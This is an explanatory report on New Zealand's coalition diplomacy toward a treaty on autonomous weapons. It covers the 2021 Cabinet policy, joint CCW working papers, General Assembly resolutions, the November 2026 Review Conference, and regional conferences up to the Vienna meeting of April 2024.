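# New Zealand's work with like-minded states and regional conferences on autonomous weapons

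## What does New Zealand want, and why does it seek it through coalitions?

New Zealand wants a treaty that would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. Its government adopted that aim in November 2021 and told its diplomats to pursue it by building a coalition. Much of the work since then has gone into joint papers and resolutions at the United Nations. Conferences have also taken place outside the main talks, most importantly in Costa Rica in 2023 and Vienna in 2024.

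An autonomous weapon system (AWS) is a weapon that, once someone has activated it, can use sensors and software to select and engage targets without further human intervention. UN documents often call these "lethal autonomous weapons systems" (LAWS), but the Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT), which runs New Zealand's disarmament diplomacy, omits "lethal". MFAT's *New Zealand submission to the Secretary-General of the United Nations* (2024) says that lethality is not a formal term in international humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, and that the government's concern is the use of force, whether or not it kills.

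The definition covers some old weapons. When asked in 2025 what autonomous weapons it had, the New Zealand Defence Force (2025) named only the Phalanx, a close-in gun that has defended some of its navy's ships for decades. Few people object to the Phalanx. The debate is about more autonomous systems, up to weapons that would search for human targets without human control.

### Talks that one state can stop

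The main talks on whether to negotiate over autonomous weapons take place in Geneva under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a framework treaty to which states attach separate protocols on particular weapons. Its members, the High Contracting Parties, took up the subject in 2013, when they told their chair to convene informal meetings of experts, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2016 they set up a Group of Governmental Experts (GGE), which meets twice a year. Despite its name, the group is open to every CCW party, according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, and observers and civil society groups also attend. The GGE drafts and recommends, but only the parties can adopt anything, at their yearly meetings or at a Review Conference roughly every five years.

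All of them decide by consensus. In the CCW, any one of the 128 parties can therefore block an agreement, as ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) explains. The rule affects small decisions as well as large ones. In 2021 a few delegations, particularly India and Cuba, objected to most of the GGE's draft report, and according to SIPRI the Belgian chair had to reissue it as a summary under his own name. That year's Review Conference therefore had little of substance to build on.

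The next Review Conference, in November 2026, followed the same pattern on a larger scale. By midweek 98 states supported a legally binding instrument, meaning a treaty or a protocol to one, according to *98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*, a tally by Stop Killer Robots, the international campaign for a treaty. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate". Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, reports that the majority gave up one phrase after another during the last night, until at about 3:30 in the morning "negotiate" became "elaborate" and the reference to prohibitions and restrictions was removed. Løvold writes for Lex International, an advocacy group that wants a treaty, but the agreed wording supports the main point. The parties are to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" whose legal status is unsettled.

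The convention has a way round a veto. Under Article 8, as Stop Killer Robots (2026) points out, one or more states can propose a new protocol in writing to the UN Secretary-General, who then asks all the parties for their views. If a majority agree, currently at least 65, a negotiating conference follows, open to every state.

Unlike the CCW, the UN General Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, decides by vote, and no state has a veto. Assembly resolutions do not themselves make treaty law, but the Assembly can start negotiations that do. Human Rights Watch (2021) cited the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons as a precedent, though it preferred a third route, a stand-alone process of willing states like those that produced the bans on landmines and cluster munitions. The weakness of both alternatives is that a treaty binds only the states that join it, and states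 that rely on nuclear weapons still oppose the nuclear ban. The attraction of the CCW is that Russia and the United States take part, but their participation is also a drawback for anyone who wants a treaty soon.

### What ministers agreed in 2021

New Zealand was late to decide whether to support new law on autonomous weapons. For years its officials were "in listening mode", as Human Rights Watch put it, and successive foreign ministers could not make up their minds. The Cabinet External Relations and Security Committee, chaired by Prime Minister Jacinda Ardern, made the decision on 16 November 2021. The two-page minute, New Zealand Cabinet's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2021), is more hedged than the announcement that followed.

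Ministers noted that some autonomous weapons offer military benefits and that New Zealand's "close military partners" are pursuing them. They also noted that unregulated systems would pose serious legal, ethical and security risks. They then agreed on a nine-point position.

The first is that the world urgently needs new rules on developing and using these weapons, "including to enable the realisation of their potential military benefits". Campaigners for a ban would not describe the purpose of new rules this way. Under the second, New Zealand advocates a legally binding instrument but will also support interim steps such as guidelines, declarations or norms, "without prejudice to the future adoption of legally binding measures". This means that agreeing to voluntary measures must not become a reason to stop short of a treaty.

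The next three points set out what the treaty should contain. Because autonomy comes in degrees, ministers wanted a range of controls rather than a single rule. They agreed to pursue an explicit ban on systems "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal or ethical requirements". For all other autonomous weapons, they wanted controls or positive obligations (things a state must do) to ensure sufficient human control or oversight throughout the weapon's life. Diplomats call this the two-tier approach, which prohibits autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully and regulates the others. A sixth point added support for stronger weapons reviews, the legal checks that states carry out on new weapons.

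The remaining paragraphs set out how New Zealand would pursue its aims. It would press for a "forward-leaning mandate" for the GGE at the Review Conference that December, and would stay open to other opportunities. Under paragraph 5.9, the last of the nine, it would seek a leadership role in building a "diverse, inclusive, and effective coalition" of states, experts and civil society groups to work on the rules within the CCW and in "any other credible fora that emerge". Ministers had therefore authorised their diplomats to work outside the CCW before its talks in Geneva failed again.

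The domestic campaigners who had spent eight years asking for such a policy welcomed it but raised three concerns. The Aotearoa New Zealand Campaign to Stop Killer Robots objected, in *NZ Killer Robots Policy Welcome At Critical Juncture*, that the policy did not propose to ban weapons that target people and that it contained no national legislation, which Parliament could pass on its own. The campaign also feared that states keen on autonomous weapons would promote interim measures to delay a treaty, a concern that resurfaced in 2024.

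### Why a small state needs company

Mary Wareham, an arms control expert at Human Rights Watch, described the strategy in a Washington Post report that The Nation Thailand carried in December 2021. She said a country of some five million people "cannot lead" alone, but can make a big impact when it joins like-minded states in a core group that agrees on a plan and commits to new law.

New Zealand has worked through coalitions before. MFAT's *New Zealand Disarmament and Arms Control Strategy 2024-2026* cites the country's active part in the Convention on Cluster Munitions and the Arms Trade Treaty, and ties disarmament to a rules-based system in which smaller states can "safely prosper". The strategy also acknowledges limited resources and the need to choose where to spend effort. A joint paper divides the drafting and lobbying among several foreign ministries.

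The CCW does not vote, so a coalition there can do little more than propose a detailed text and show which states object. Numbers count for more in the General Assembly, which may be why MFAT, "in recognition of the limits of the CCW", backed a resolution there in 2023 alongside its work in Geneva. There is also a fairness argument for using the Assembly. MFAT told the UN in May 2024 that most of the convention's parties, then 126, are in the "Global North", whereas the Assembly includes every UN member.

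### The position after two changes of Parliament

A coalition of the National, ACT and New Zealand First parties replaced the Labour government in November 2023. Winston Peters became foreign minister, and disarmament went to an associate minister, Todd McClay, instead of a separate disarmament minister. The new government reconfirmed the policy in January 2024. A New Zealand diplomat, Nicholas Clutterbuck, told the GGE this in MFAT's *CCW Group of Governmental Experts on Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* and endorsed the two-tier approach by name.

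MFAT set out the position most fully in its submission to the UN Secretary-General that May. The submission keeps both tiers and adds the legal reasoning that the Cabinet minute lacked. IHL requires an attacker to distinguish combatants from protected people, and a combatant can become protected in a moment, for example by being wounded. An attacker must also judge whether the expected harm to civilians is out of proportion to the military advantage. MFAT doubts that anyone can reduce such a judgement to instructions for a machine, because it depends on context and predictions. If nobody can make the judgement properly, it is also hard to say which precautions are feasible. If the chain of human responsibility breaks, nobody is accountable for a violation. In MFAT's view, weapons reviews help, but they follow no common standard, and states need not share the results.

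In 2021, ministers wanted to ban systems that fall short of legal *or* ethical requirements. The 2024 text applies the ban to systems that cannot comply with IHL *and* fail to meet relevant ethical requirements. Read strictly, that is narrower, since a weapon would have to fail on both counts, but the change may just be loose drafting. Clutterbuck's version for the GGE would ban weapons that cannot comply with IHL, with ethical concerns "duly reflected".

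MFAT says it is not seeking a blanket ban because autonomous weapons that meet the legal and ethical requirements may have legitimate military uses, and because a total ban would not be constructive or win broad support "at this time". The first reason is a matter of principle, but the second is a forecast and could change. A ban on everything within the definition would also cover the navy's Phalanx guns.

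The public seems less patient. In 2021 the polling firm Colmar Brunton surveyed 2,000 New Zealanders for the ministry, and 72% opposed the use of autonomous weapons in war. Many of them said it would cross a moral line. Human Rights Watch reported that opposition was 81% among women and 62% among men, and that opponents outnumbered supporters in every group by age, ethnicity, region, income and education. The ministry cites the survey in support of its position, but these opponents rejected autonomous weapons in general, while the government wants to ban only some of them. It is hard to tell how much the two positions differ, because people who oppose autonomous weapons may not be thinking of a ship's defensive gun.

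The general election of 7 November 2026 has so far changed neither the policy nor the people in charge of it. On 6 December National was still in talks with ACT, New Zealand First and a new party, Opportunity, according to The News International's *NZ announces PM Luxon as acting finance minister* (2026). 1News' *Luxon steps in as acting finance minister as five ministers depart* (2026) reported that five ministers were about to leave office; neither Peters nor McClay was among them. At the Review Conference, which opened nine days after the vote, New Zealand was one of seven states that proposed starting negotiations. The next government could still reopen the question, as the last one did before reconfirming the policy.

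### Partners who want a freer hand

New Zealand works most closely on this treaty with states other than its closest military partners. Phil Twyford, the disarmament minister who announced the policy in 2021, said the risks could be addressed while "maintaining interoperability with key defence partners" (RNZ, *Government keen to play lead role in banning and regulating killer robots*, 2021). Interoperability is the ability of different armed forces to fight alongside one another using compatible equipment and procedures. The Defence Force still wants this, and according to MFAT's *New Zealand*, a 2025 submission to the UN on military AI, it intends to use AI both to improve its operations and to keep up with its partners.

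In 2025 someone used the Official Information Act to ask what safeguards keep New Zealand's information out of lethal autonomous weapons. The New Zealand Defence Force (2025) replied that its personnel use American networks when they operate alongside American forces, and that the United States controls access to those networks. National policy caveats help guide New Zealand personnel on multinational missions, but the force does not publish them, so outsiders cannot check whether they cover autonomous targeting.

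Ministers have been more open about the weapons New Zealand buys. When the government planned to spend up to $450 million on drones over four years, Judith Collins, then defence minister, ruled out any that "use AI to go around hunting people" and insisted on a human in charge. In RNZ's *'There should always be a human in charge'* (2025), the arms control researcher Marianne Hanson still saw a "slippery slope" towards American practice, while Angela Woodward, an expert on verifying weapons agreements, found Collins's assurance convincing. The Defence Force would not tell RNZ whether it had a doctrine on drones.

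The sharpest dispute is over New Zealand's endorsement of the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States had launched. New Zealand endorsed it in early 2024, within months of reconfirming its support for a treaty. Critics object that the declaration is voluntary and creates no legal obligations. In April 2025, Peace Movement Aotearoa and Stop Killer Robots Aotearoa New Zealand charged in their *Submission to the UN Secretary-General on AI in the Military Domain* (2025) that New Zealand had endorsed it "specifically to be compliant with US military doctrine". The two groups also argued that states building autonomous weapons promote "responsible AI" in order to undermine a binding treaty.

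MFAT had already given its reason for endorsing such declarations, which it calls useful for sharing good practice and building norms and regards as interim measures on the way to binding rules. Clutterbuck told the GGE that they are no substitute for those rules. This position fits the 2021 decision, which expressly allowed for declarations. The campaigners quote no document showing the motive they allege, a wish to stay close to Washington, and that motive would be compatible with MFAT's account anyway. Their older objection, that voluntary steps take the pressure off states that do not want a treaty, is stronger. New Zealand responds to it by continuing to press for binding rules while endorsing voluntary ones.

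One domestic part of the coalition that ministers described, a working group on the government's position, has paused its meetings. MFAT set up the group in 2022 to test and develop that position. According to MFAT, its members were officials from the ministry, the Defence Force, the Ministry of Defence and the police, and up to eight outsiders from universities, industry, civil society and Māori communities. Woodward was one of the outsiders. The plan was for four one-day online sessions a year under an initial twelve-month mandate. MFAT's current page, *Autonomous Weapon Systems*, lists the meetings as "currently paused" and gives neither a reason nor a date for resuming them.

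## Which states has New Zealand worked with at the UN, and what did they propose together?

The states that want a treaty on autonomous weapons are not a fixed group. Diplomats gather new signatures for each paper, statement or resolution, and a government may sign one but not the next. SIPRI (2025) found that governments weigh many factors besides whether to negotiate a treaty but rarely voice them in the talks, which may be one reason the lists keep changing. New Zealand's most regular partners are Austria, Ireland and Mexico, which are with it on every list of signatories from 2020 to 2025 discussed below. Costa Rica is on every list from August 2022.

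### Joint papers before there was a policy

New Zealand submitted joint papers more than a year before its Cabinet decided to support a treaty, including one for the GGE's September 2020 meeting with Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Chile, Germany, Ireland, Luxembourg and Mexico. According to Human Rights Watch's *Areas of Alignment* (2021), Ireland cited that paper when it told the meeting that human control is "intrinsically linked" to ethical and moral questions. At least 16 states at the meeting, including New Zealand, spoke of "meaningful human control", the campaigners' phrase for control that goes beyond approving whatever a machine suggests.

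In 2021 the group shrank from nine states to seven. Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2021 CCW Group of Governmental Experts*, an archive kept by a women's peace organisation, lists two papers that year from Austria, Brazil, Chile, Ireland, Luxembourg, Mexico and New Zealand. Belgium did not sign, probably because its ambassador was chairing the GGE, and Germany wrote with France instead. New Zealand's partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, Australia, Canada, the United Kingdom and the United States, submitted a separate paper with Japan.

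The seven states argued that a weapon can be lawful and still be unacceptable. According to Human Rights Watch's (2021) summary, they said governments should ask first whether they can use a weapon lawfully, and then whether they should use it at all. The seven wanted ethics to inform both the limits on autonomy and the positive duties of states. New Zealand, which also submitted its own paper that September, pointed out that algorithms in civilian life had already produced biased results. Human Rights Watch expected weapons that use target profiles to attack people to show the same bias, with lethal consequences.

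Some of these partners wanted more than the joint papers proposed. Brazil, Chile and Mexico, which usually spoke together, called for bans on systems that make life-and-death decisions, that nobody can be held responsible for, or that are too complex for a human to understand. Seven other Latin American states (Argentina, Costa Rica, Ecuador, El Salvador, Panama, Peru and Uruguay), together with Palestine, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, went further. They proposed a new CCW protocol that would ban fully autonomous weapons, unpredictable or inexplicable ones, and all autonomous weapons that target people.

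New Zealand did not join the ten states, and its Cabinet's policy does not ban anti-personnel systems. The ten-state proposal would prohibit any country from using an autonomous gun that recognises soldiers and fires on them, however reliable it was. New Zealand's policy would allow such a gun if it met the legal and ethical requirements and humans kept sufficient control over it, but MFAT has doubts about machines making legal judgements, so few would probably pass.

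On the last day of the Review Conference in December 2021, Switzerland read a milder statement for a larger group of 16 states: the seven, Belgium, Germany, Finland, Italy, the Netherlands, Norway, South Africa, Sweden and Switzerland itself. They said that the GGE's failure had "disappointed us deeply" and that its mandate for 2022 should have been more ambitious. They added that states that invoke consensus to protect their own positions should do so "responsibly and seldom". The 16 did not call for a treaty, although New Zealand's ministers had decided a month earlier to seek one. They conceded that states still disagreed about which weapons to regulate and how.

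### The 23-state paper of 2022

In August 2022, 23 states signed a working paper together, which the UN (2022) circulated as WP.4. They include every member of the ten-state group except El Salvador, and every member of New Zealand's earlier group of seven except Brazil. The others are Belgium, Guatemala, Kazakhstan, Liechtenstein, Malta, Nigeria, Sri Lanka and Switzerland.

The paper has the two tiers that New Zealand wants. It starts from the premise that existing law already rules out any autonomous weapon that cannot comply with IHL. In paragraph 11 the signatories commit themselves to prohibit systems "not sufficiently predictable or controllable to meet legal requirements", and to do so in a way that "addresses ethical imperatives". Paragraph 12 deals with all other autonomous weapons and gives four examples of the limits that states could agree:

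- limits on the type of target;
- limits on how long a weapon operates, over what area and on what scale;
- requirements for human control, so that people can oversee the weapon, intervene in time and switch it off;
- procedures to ensure that operators have the information and the authority to control it.

For example, a rule of the first kind might allow a weapon to attack only incoming missiles, and one of the second kind might restrict it to a stretch of sea for an hour.

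Paragraph 11 closely resembles paragraph 5.4 of the Cabinet minute, which has the same phrase but ends it with "legal or ethical requirements". The main difference is that the minute's ban would cover a weapon that failed only the ethical requirements, while in the joint paper the law determines which weapons are banned and ethics affects how states go about the prohibition. Clutterbuck's 2024 wording for the GGE, with ethical concerns "duly reflected", was closer to the joint paper than to the minute.

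The similar wording does not show who influenced whom. New Zealand could have supplied the phrase, since the minute came nine months before the paper. But both texts may use the vocabulary of the talks, because the ten-state group was already writing in 2021 about weapons "lacking sufficient predictability", and the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) had proposed a ban on unpredictable weapons.

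The 23 signatories reached agreement by keeping the paper's wording vague. They asked for "rules and limits" without naming a treaty or protocol. They also did not propose a ban on anti-personnel weapons, which nine of them had wanted a year earlier, although the line about types of target leaves room for one. Like New Zealand's policy, the paper accepts voluntary measures as a complement to international rules but not as a replacement. The signatories also warned that the CCW would remain a viable forum only if it produced a substantive result.

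### Resolutions in New York

The coalition also worked through the General Assembly. In October 2022, 70 states made a joint statement to the First Committee. According to Stop Killer Robots, the Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons built on that statement a year later. New Zealand was probably among the 70, given how many of these texts it signed, but this is unconfirmed.

Austria and a cross-regional group introduced that first resolution, 78/241 (Stop Killer Robots, 2024). It led to the Secretary-General's report, for which MFAT wrote its 2024 submission. The Future of Life Institute (2024), which campaigns on the risks of AI, includes the vote and the conferences held outside Geneva and New York in its history of the talks.

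New Zealand's role in the resolutions seems to have grown. In November 2024 its ambassador in Geneva, Lucy Duncan, said New Zealand had "again supported Austria's resolution" (MFAT's *Meeting of High Contracting Parties to the UN Convention*). A year later the diplomat Kate de Boer called New Zealand "a main sponsor" in MFAT's *2025 UNGA First Committee Cluster statement* (2025). The UN General Assembly's *List of proposals contained in the report of the First Committee* (2025) shows that the UN treats main sponsors and co-sponsors as separate categories.

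New Zealand's role may have changed less than the two descriptions suggest. The catalogue entry for the UN General Assembly's 2024 draft, *Lethal autonomous weapons systems*, lists New Zealand among the 16 states that tabled it, separately from the 12 that added their names later. In 2025, New Zealand was one of 21 states that put forward the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), and ten more joined them before the committee voted.

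The 2024 General Assembly resolution mandated informal consultations in New York, which for the first time brought in all states, including those outside the CCW, according to Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024). Only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against the resolution in the full Assembly. Human Rights Watch (2025) saw the consultations as a way to make progress despite India, Israel, Russia and the United States, which it accused of exploiting the consensus rule in Geneva to block negotiations. Duncan said the consultations would complement the GGE and add "momentum and inclusivity".

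Delegates from 96 states attended the consultations in May 2025. New Zealand spoke on 12 May, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Statements to the 2025 Informal Consultations on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems*.

The 2025 resolution did not continue them. New Zealand and the other sponsors only encouraged states to hold "further exchanges", and called on the CCW's parties to finish the GGE's text "with a view to future negotiations". In *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), Stop Killer Robots called this a "modest approach" intended to support the GGE without prejudging its results. The sponsors had a reason for restraint, since the GGE's mandate still had a year to run. But the resolution also returned the initiative to the CCW, where any party can block a decision.

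The table gives the votes for and against each resolution, followed by the abstentions.

| Resolution | First Committee | General Assembly | New Zealand's part | Votes reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 78/241 (2023) | 164–5–8 | 152 in favour | Supporter | Future of Life Institute; Stop Killer Robots |
| 79/62 (2024) | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | One of 16 states that tabled the draft | Stop Killer Robots; Human Rights Watch |
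| 80/57 (2025) | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | One of 21 states that tabled the draft; "a main sponsor" | Stop Killer Robots; UN General Assembly |

In 2026, 163 states voted for a fourth resolution, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*. Many more states have voted for these resolutions than want to start negotiating a treaty. A government could vote for the 2025 text, for instance, without accepting that any new rules must be binding.

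### A draft to negotiate from

In 2023 the CCW's parties told the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the result would be a treaty. From 2024 the chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, put those elements into a rolling text, which he revised as the talks went on. The text followed the two-tier approach.

In September 2025, Brazil spoke for 42 states, including New Zealand. Brazil's *Joint statement to the September 2025 session of the CCW GGE LAWS* (2025) called the draft rolling text a "sufficient basis for negotiations" and welcomed the growing agreement on "context-appropriate human judgement and control". The group said any remaining disputes could be left to the negotiations. The 42 included France, Germany, Italy and Pakistan, so the group was no longer mainly small states. None of New Zealand's Five Eyes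 partners signed.

The UN (2025) circulated the same text as a working paper for the CCW's annual meeting that November, on behalf of 44 states that still included New Zealand. Angola, Hungary, Mozambique and Nigeria had joined, while Malawi and Samoa were no longer listed. States had little chance to argue the case at the meeting, which lasted 31 minutes and had no general debate, according to Reaching Critical Will.

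Support grew quickly in 2026. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026), written for the Stop Killer Robots campaign, counts 46 states across the two texts of 2025 and another 26 that declared support at the GGE's session in March 2026. The African Group also backed a binding instrument at that session. In September, Brazil read an updated statement for 47 states, including four not counted before, which brought the total to 76. Of these, 70 are CCW parties.

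Whether New Zealand signed the September statement is unconfirmed, but the total of 76 includes it because that total carries forward the 2025 signatories. New Zealand was less prominent in the debates, and was not among the 26 countries that spoke at least five times in the March session. That group included Austria, Ireland and Mexico, and Austria spoke more often than any country except Russia.

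The count is an imperfect measure of support for a treaty. Some of the 76 have not yet said that the instrument should be legally binding, and all of them endorsed versions of the text from before the GGE changed it at its last session.

The GGE adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September. In den Bosch described the contents to a preparatory meeting soon afterwards, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The agreed elements cover what counts as a lethal autonomous weapon, how IHL applies, the need for human judgement and control, ways to reduce risks, and accountability. The GGE recommended that the Review Conference endorse them and decide by consensus how to continue the work.

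Austria told the same meeting that the report was "quite below our expectations", because a few delegations had forced late changes and the deletion of important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch (2026) also found the report "significantly watered down". Austria still wanted negotiations to start from the report, and argued that another mandate limited to discussion would settle nothing. Russia welcomed the report but saw no convincing argument for new restrictions, and wanted the GGE to remain a forum for discussion.

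### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Review Conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. In a video message, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged delegates to move towards a binding instrument with "clear prohibitions and restrictions" (Deen, *UN's Attempt to Regulate Killer Robots Hits a Dead End*, 2026). New Zealand and six other states proposed starting negotiations, and nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules. The Austrian daily Heute, in *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026), named the United States, Russia, India and Israel as the opponents.

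The conference ran overnight into Saturday 21 November. Its chair, Julien Thöni, announced that the 128 participating states would start drafting an international instrument over the next two years, according to The Brussels Times' *UN reaches agreement at conference on 'killer robots'* (2026). The states agreed on a mandate to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument", but it does not include the prohibitions and restrictions that Guterres had asked for.

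The GGE will draft the instrument until 2028, and the parties left it to the GGE to recommend whether it should be legally binding, the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞 reported in *自律型兵器、法的拘束力ある規制の交渉入りに合意できず 28年までルールの文書づくり続く* (2026). Because the GGE works by consensus, Russia can block a recommendation for a treaty, and New Zealand or any other party can block one for voluntary guidelines. The GGE could quite possibly recommend nothing.

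That prospect has revived the argument about leaving the CCW. Human Rights Watch urged states as early as 2021 to negotiate elsewhere if the convention would not give them a mandate, and Stop Killer Robots has long doubted that a consensus forum can act boldly on humanitarian harm. Others want to keep the talks in the CCW. Russia told the September meeting that discussing the weapons elsewhere would be counterproductive, and the United Kingdom called the CCW "uniquely suited" to the work and said it grounds the discussions in IHL. A treaty made without the main military powers might not restrain them, though Human Rights Watch argues that the ban on cluster munitions influenced even the United States, which never joined it.

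New Zealand has kept open the options of negotiating inside and outside the CCW. Its Cabinet authorised work in other credible forums, but Duncan told the CCW's parties in 2024 that the convention has "continued value", and the joint paper of November 2025 called for negotiations "within the CCW". The Article 8 procedure would avoid the choice, because it leads to a protocol under the convention but needs only a majority to convene the negotiating conference. Seventy parties have backed negotiations on the GGE's text, five more than the procedure requires. But some of them might not vote to convene the conference, because it is easier for a government to support talks that Russia can veto than to help start talks that Russia can't block.

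## What part did New Zealand play in the conferences held outside the Geneva talks?

New Zealand attended at least two of the conferences on autonomous weapons that governments have held outside the CCW. It was an observer in Costa Rica in February 2023, where Latin American and Caribbean states called for a treaty. It was a full participant in Vienna in April 2024, where it made a statement and endorsed the chair's summary. It was also one of three hosts of a regional disarmament meeting in Manila in April 2026 whose agenda included these weapons.

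A government that holds its own conference can invite states that do not belong to the CCW, including some in the Caribbean and Asia. Alexander Kmentt, now Austria's ambassador in Geneva and previously its director for disarmament, told Asian governments that the convention lacked universality "in particular in your region" (Kmentt, 2026, *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*).

The host of a conference also chooses its subjects. The GGE concentrates on how IHL applies, and Kmentt listed proliferation, peace and security, human rights and international criminal law as subjects this leaves out. Human rights are relevant because police and border guards could use the same weapons in peacetime, when IHL does not apply. MFAT wrote in May 2024 that some countries could foreseeably use autonomous weapons in law enforcement, and that authoritarian governments might use them against minorities.

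No state can veto the result, either. The host can write a summary on its own authority, or the willing states can adopt a declaration without the others. But such a text doesn't bind even the states that adopt it, and a military power that dislikes it can ignore it.

Diplomats and campaigners disagree about what these meetings are for. In *GGE LAWS Statement Chair Vienna AWS Conference*, the GGE's chair, Robert in den Bosch, hoped they would stimulate the talks in Geneva, where he said "the important actors" already took part. In Just Security's *Regional Solidarity Crucial in Future Treaty Negotiations*, Bonnie Docherty and Mary Wareham of Human Rights Watch wanted states to move the talks from the CCW to another forum. Citing earlier treaties, they argued that like-minded states can negotiate a treaty in 15 months or less if they can vote.

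New Zealand's Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade (MFAT) praised the conferences for "building momentum toward binding international action" but promised to stay active in the GGE. It complained that international organisations and civil society had recently found it harder to take part in the Geneva talks. In its view, past weapons treaties often advanced only after such groups had brought new evidence.

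### Costa Rica, February 2023

The Costa Rican government and FUNPADEM, a local non-governmental organisation, convened the first regional conference of governments on autonomous weapons, held near San José on 23 and 24 February 2023. In *ICRC president statement to the Regional Conference*, Spoljaric Egger (2023) asked the region's governments to commit to negotiating a treaty that would ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. She also reminded them that they had helped stop the CCW from adopting a weaker standard on cluster munitions after other states had banned those weapons.

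The states responded with the Belén Communiqué, in which they pledged to "collaborate to promote the urgent negotiation" of a legally binding instrument with prohibitions and regulations. They did not specify which weapons it should prohibit. They called meaningful human control "paramount" and invoked the Martens Clause, a provision of IHL under which the principles of humanity and the public conscience protect people where no treaty does.

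The states recognised a need to work in "other multilateral fora" as well as the CCW, but they did not choose a forum for the negotiations. They also did not set out a roadmap, as the British disarmament group Article 36 noted in *Latin American and Caribbean states lead the way towards a treaty* (2023). Article 36 still considered the communiqué important because it made political work outside the CCW normal and gave other regions a model.

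Accounts of the conference differ on how many states took part. The Costa Rica News' *Costa Rica Agrees on the Need to Regulate Autonomous Weapons* refers to representatives of 33 countries. Scoop's *NZ Killer Robots Campaign Welcomes Major Step Forward* (2023), a press release from the New Zealand campaign, lists 29 states from the region as present but attributes the communiqué to 33. The region has 33 sovereign states, and the four missing from the list are Dominica, Grenada, Nicaragua, and Saint Kitts and Nevis. So 33 seems to be the number of states in the region, in whose name the conference issued its call, and 29 the number that attended. It is unclear whether the four absent governments agreed to the text separately.

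New Zealand is not one of the 33. According to Just Security, it was one of 13 observers from outside the region, with Austria, Belgium, France, Germany, Ireland, Japan, the Netherlands, Nigeria, the Philippines, Russia, Switzerland and the United States. Attending as an observer did not imply support for the communiqué, since Russia and the United States both oppose a treaty. Because the text was regional, the absence of New Zealand's name does not imply disagreement either. The political declaration that the United States had unveiled a week earlier was open to all states, and New Zealand endorsed a later version of it.

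Campaigners in New Zealand wanted the government to do more than attend. With the GGE due to meet the following week, they asked in the Scoop release whether New Zealand would "finally act on its autonomous weapon systems policy" of November 2021. The question left out the 23-state paper that New Zealand had signed six months before. But in that paper the states had asked only for "rules and limits", while 33 governments had now explicitly called for a treaty.

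Later that year, according to Kmentt, New Zealand was one of the 11 states that tabled the General Assembly's first resolution on autonomous weapons. Costa Rica, the Philippines and Sierra Leone, which each hosted a regional conference, also tabled it. New Zealand was therefore working closely with these hosts, although it held no regional conference of its own.

### Luxembourg, Port of Spain, Manila and Freetown

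Four more meetings took place before Vienna. MFAT told the UN in May 2024 that New Zealand "was pleased to participate in several of these events", but did not name them. The accounts of the four meetings do not establish which ones New Zealand attended.

Luxembourg's defence minister, François Bausch, hosted a public conference on autonomous weapons on 25 and 26 April 2023, but New Zealand's attendance is unconfirmed. The Luxembourg government's *Luxembourg Autonomous Weapons Systems Conference* (2023) gives the conference's purpose as raising awareness and letting officials, industry, academics and civil society discuss the risks. The panels covered politics, military uses, regulation, technical problems and ethics. Costa Rica's deputy foreign minister, Christian Guillermet-Fernández, said there that a treaty would need a strong consensus on human control. Article 36's *Luxembourg Autonomous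 Weapons Systems Conference 2023* (2023) calls the meeting "less ambitious" than the one in Costa Rica.

The Caribbean Community (CARICOM) met in Port of Spain, Trinidad and Tobago, on 5 and 6 September 2023. According to CARICOM, its declaration called for the "urgent pursuit" of a binding instrument. The wording quoted in Stop Killer Robots' *Historic Declaration Adopted at CARICOM Conference* is more specific than the Belén pledge. The Caribbean states wanted to prohibit weapons that are unpredictable or uncontrollable and can use force without meaningful human control, as well as weapons "designed or employed to apply force against persons", and to regulate other autonomous weapons. New Zealand's policy does not include the ban on anti-personnel systems. Nothing shows that New Zealand attended, and as a non-member it was not a party to the declaration.

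New Zealand would have been a more natural guest at the Manila meeting of 13 and 14 December 2023, which the Philippines held to gather views from the Indo-Pacific. Delegates discussed technology, humanitarian and ethical questions, and possible rules, including a draft sixth protocol to the CCW that the Philippines supported. The Philippine Department of Foreign Affairs' *Philippines Calls for Indo-Pacific Voices to Address Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Risks* (2023) counts 24 states from the region and five observer states, but names only Palau, whose vice-president spoke. The department's *SFA Manalo Called on Indo-Pacific States to Actively Shape Rules* (2023), issued on the opening day, gives attendance as "more than 30 countries". Neither count shows whether New Zealand attended.

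In April 2024 Sierra Leone hosted West African states in Freetown. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Regional and global conferences and other initiatives related to LAWS* (2025) calls the resulting declaration "strong", along with the Latin American and Caribbean ones, and says such efforts helped move the issue beyond Geneva. New Zealand's attendance is also unconfirmed.

"Several" usually means more than two, so New Zealand probably attended at least one event besides those in Costa Rica and Vienna. Manila is the most likely of the four. But MFAT was writing about "international and regional events/initiatives" in general, and may have meant a broader meeting on military AI, such as the one the Netherlands held with South Korea in The Hague in February 2023.

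### Vienna, April 2024

Austria's conference, "Humanity at the Crossroads", met in the Hofburg palace on 29 and 30 April 2024. More than 1,000 people came, including delegates from 144 states. In its submission to the UN Secretary-General, Austria called the conference the largest gathering so far on autonomous weapons specifically.

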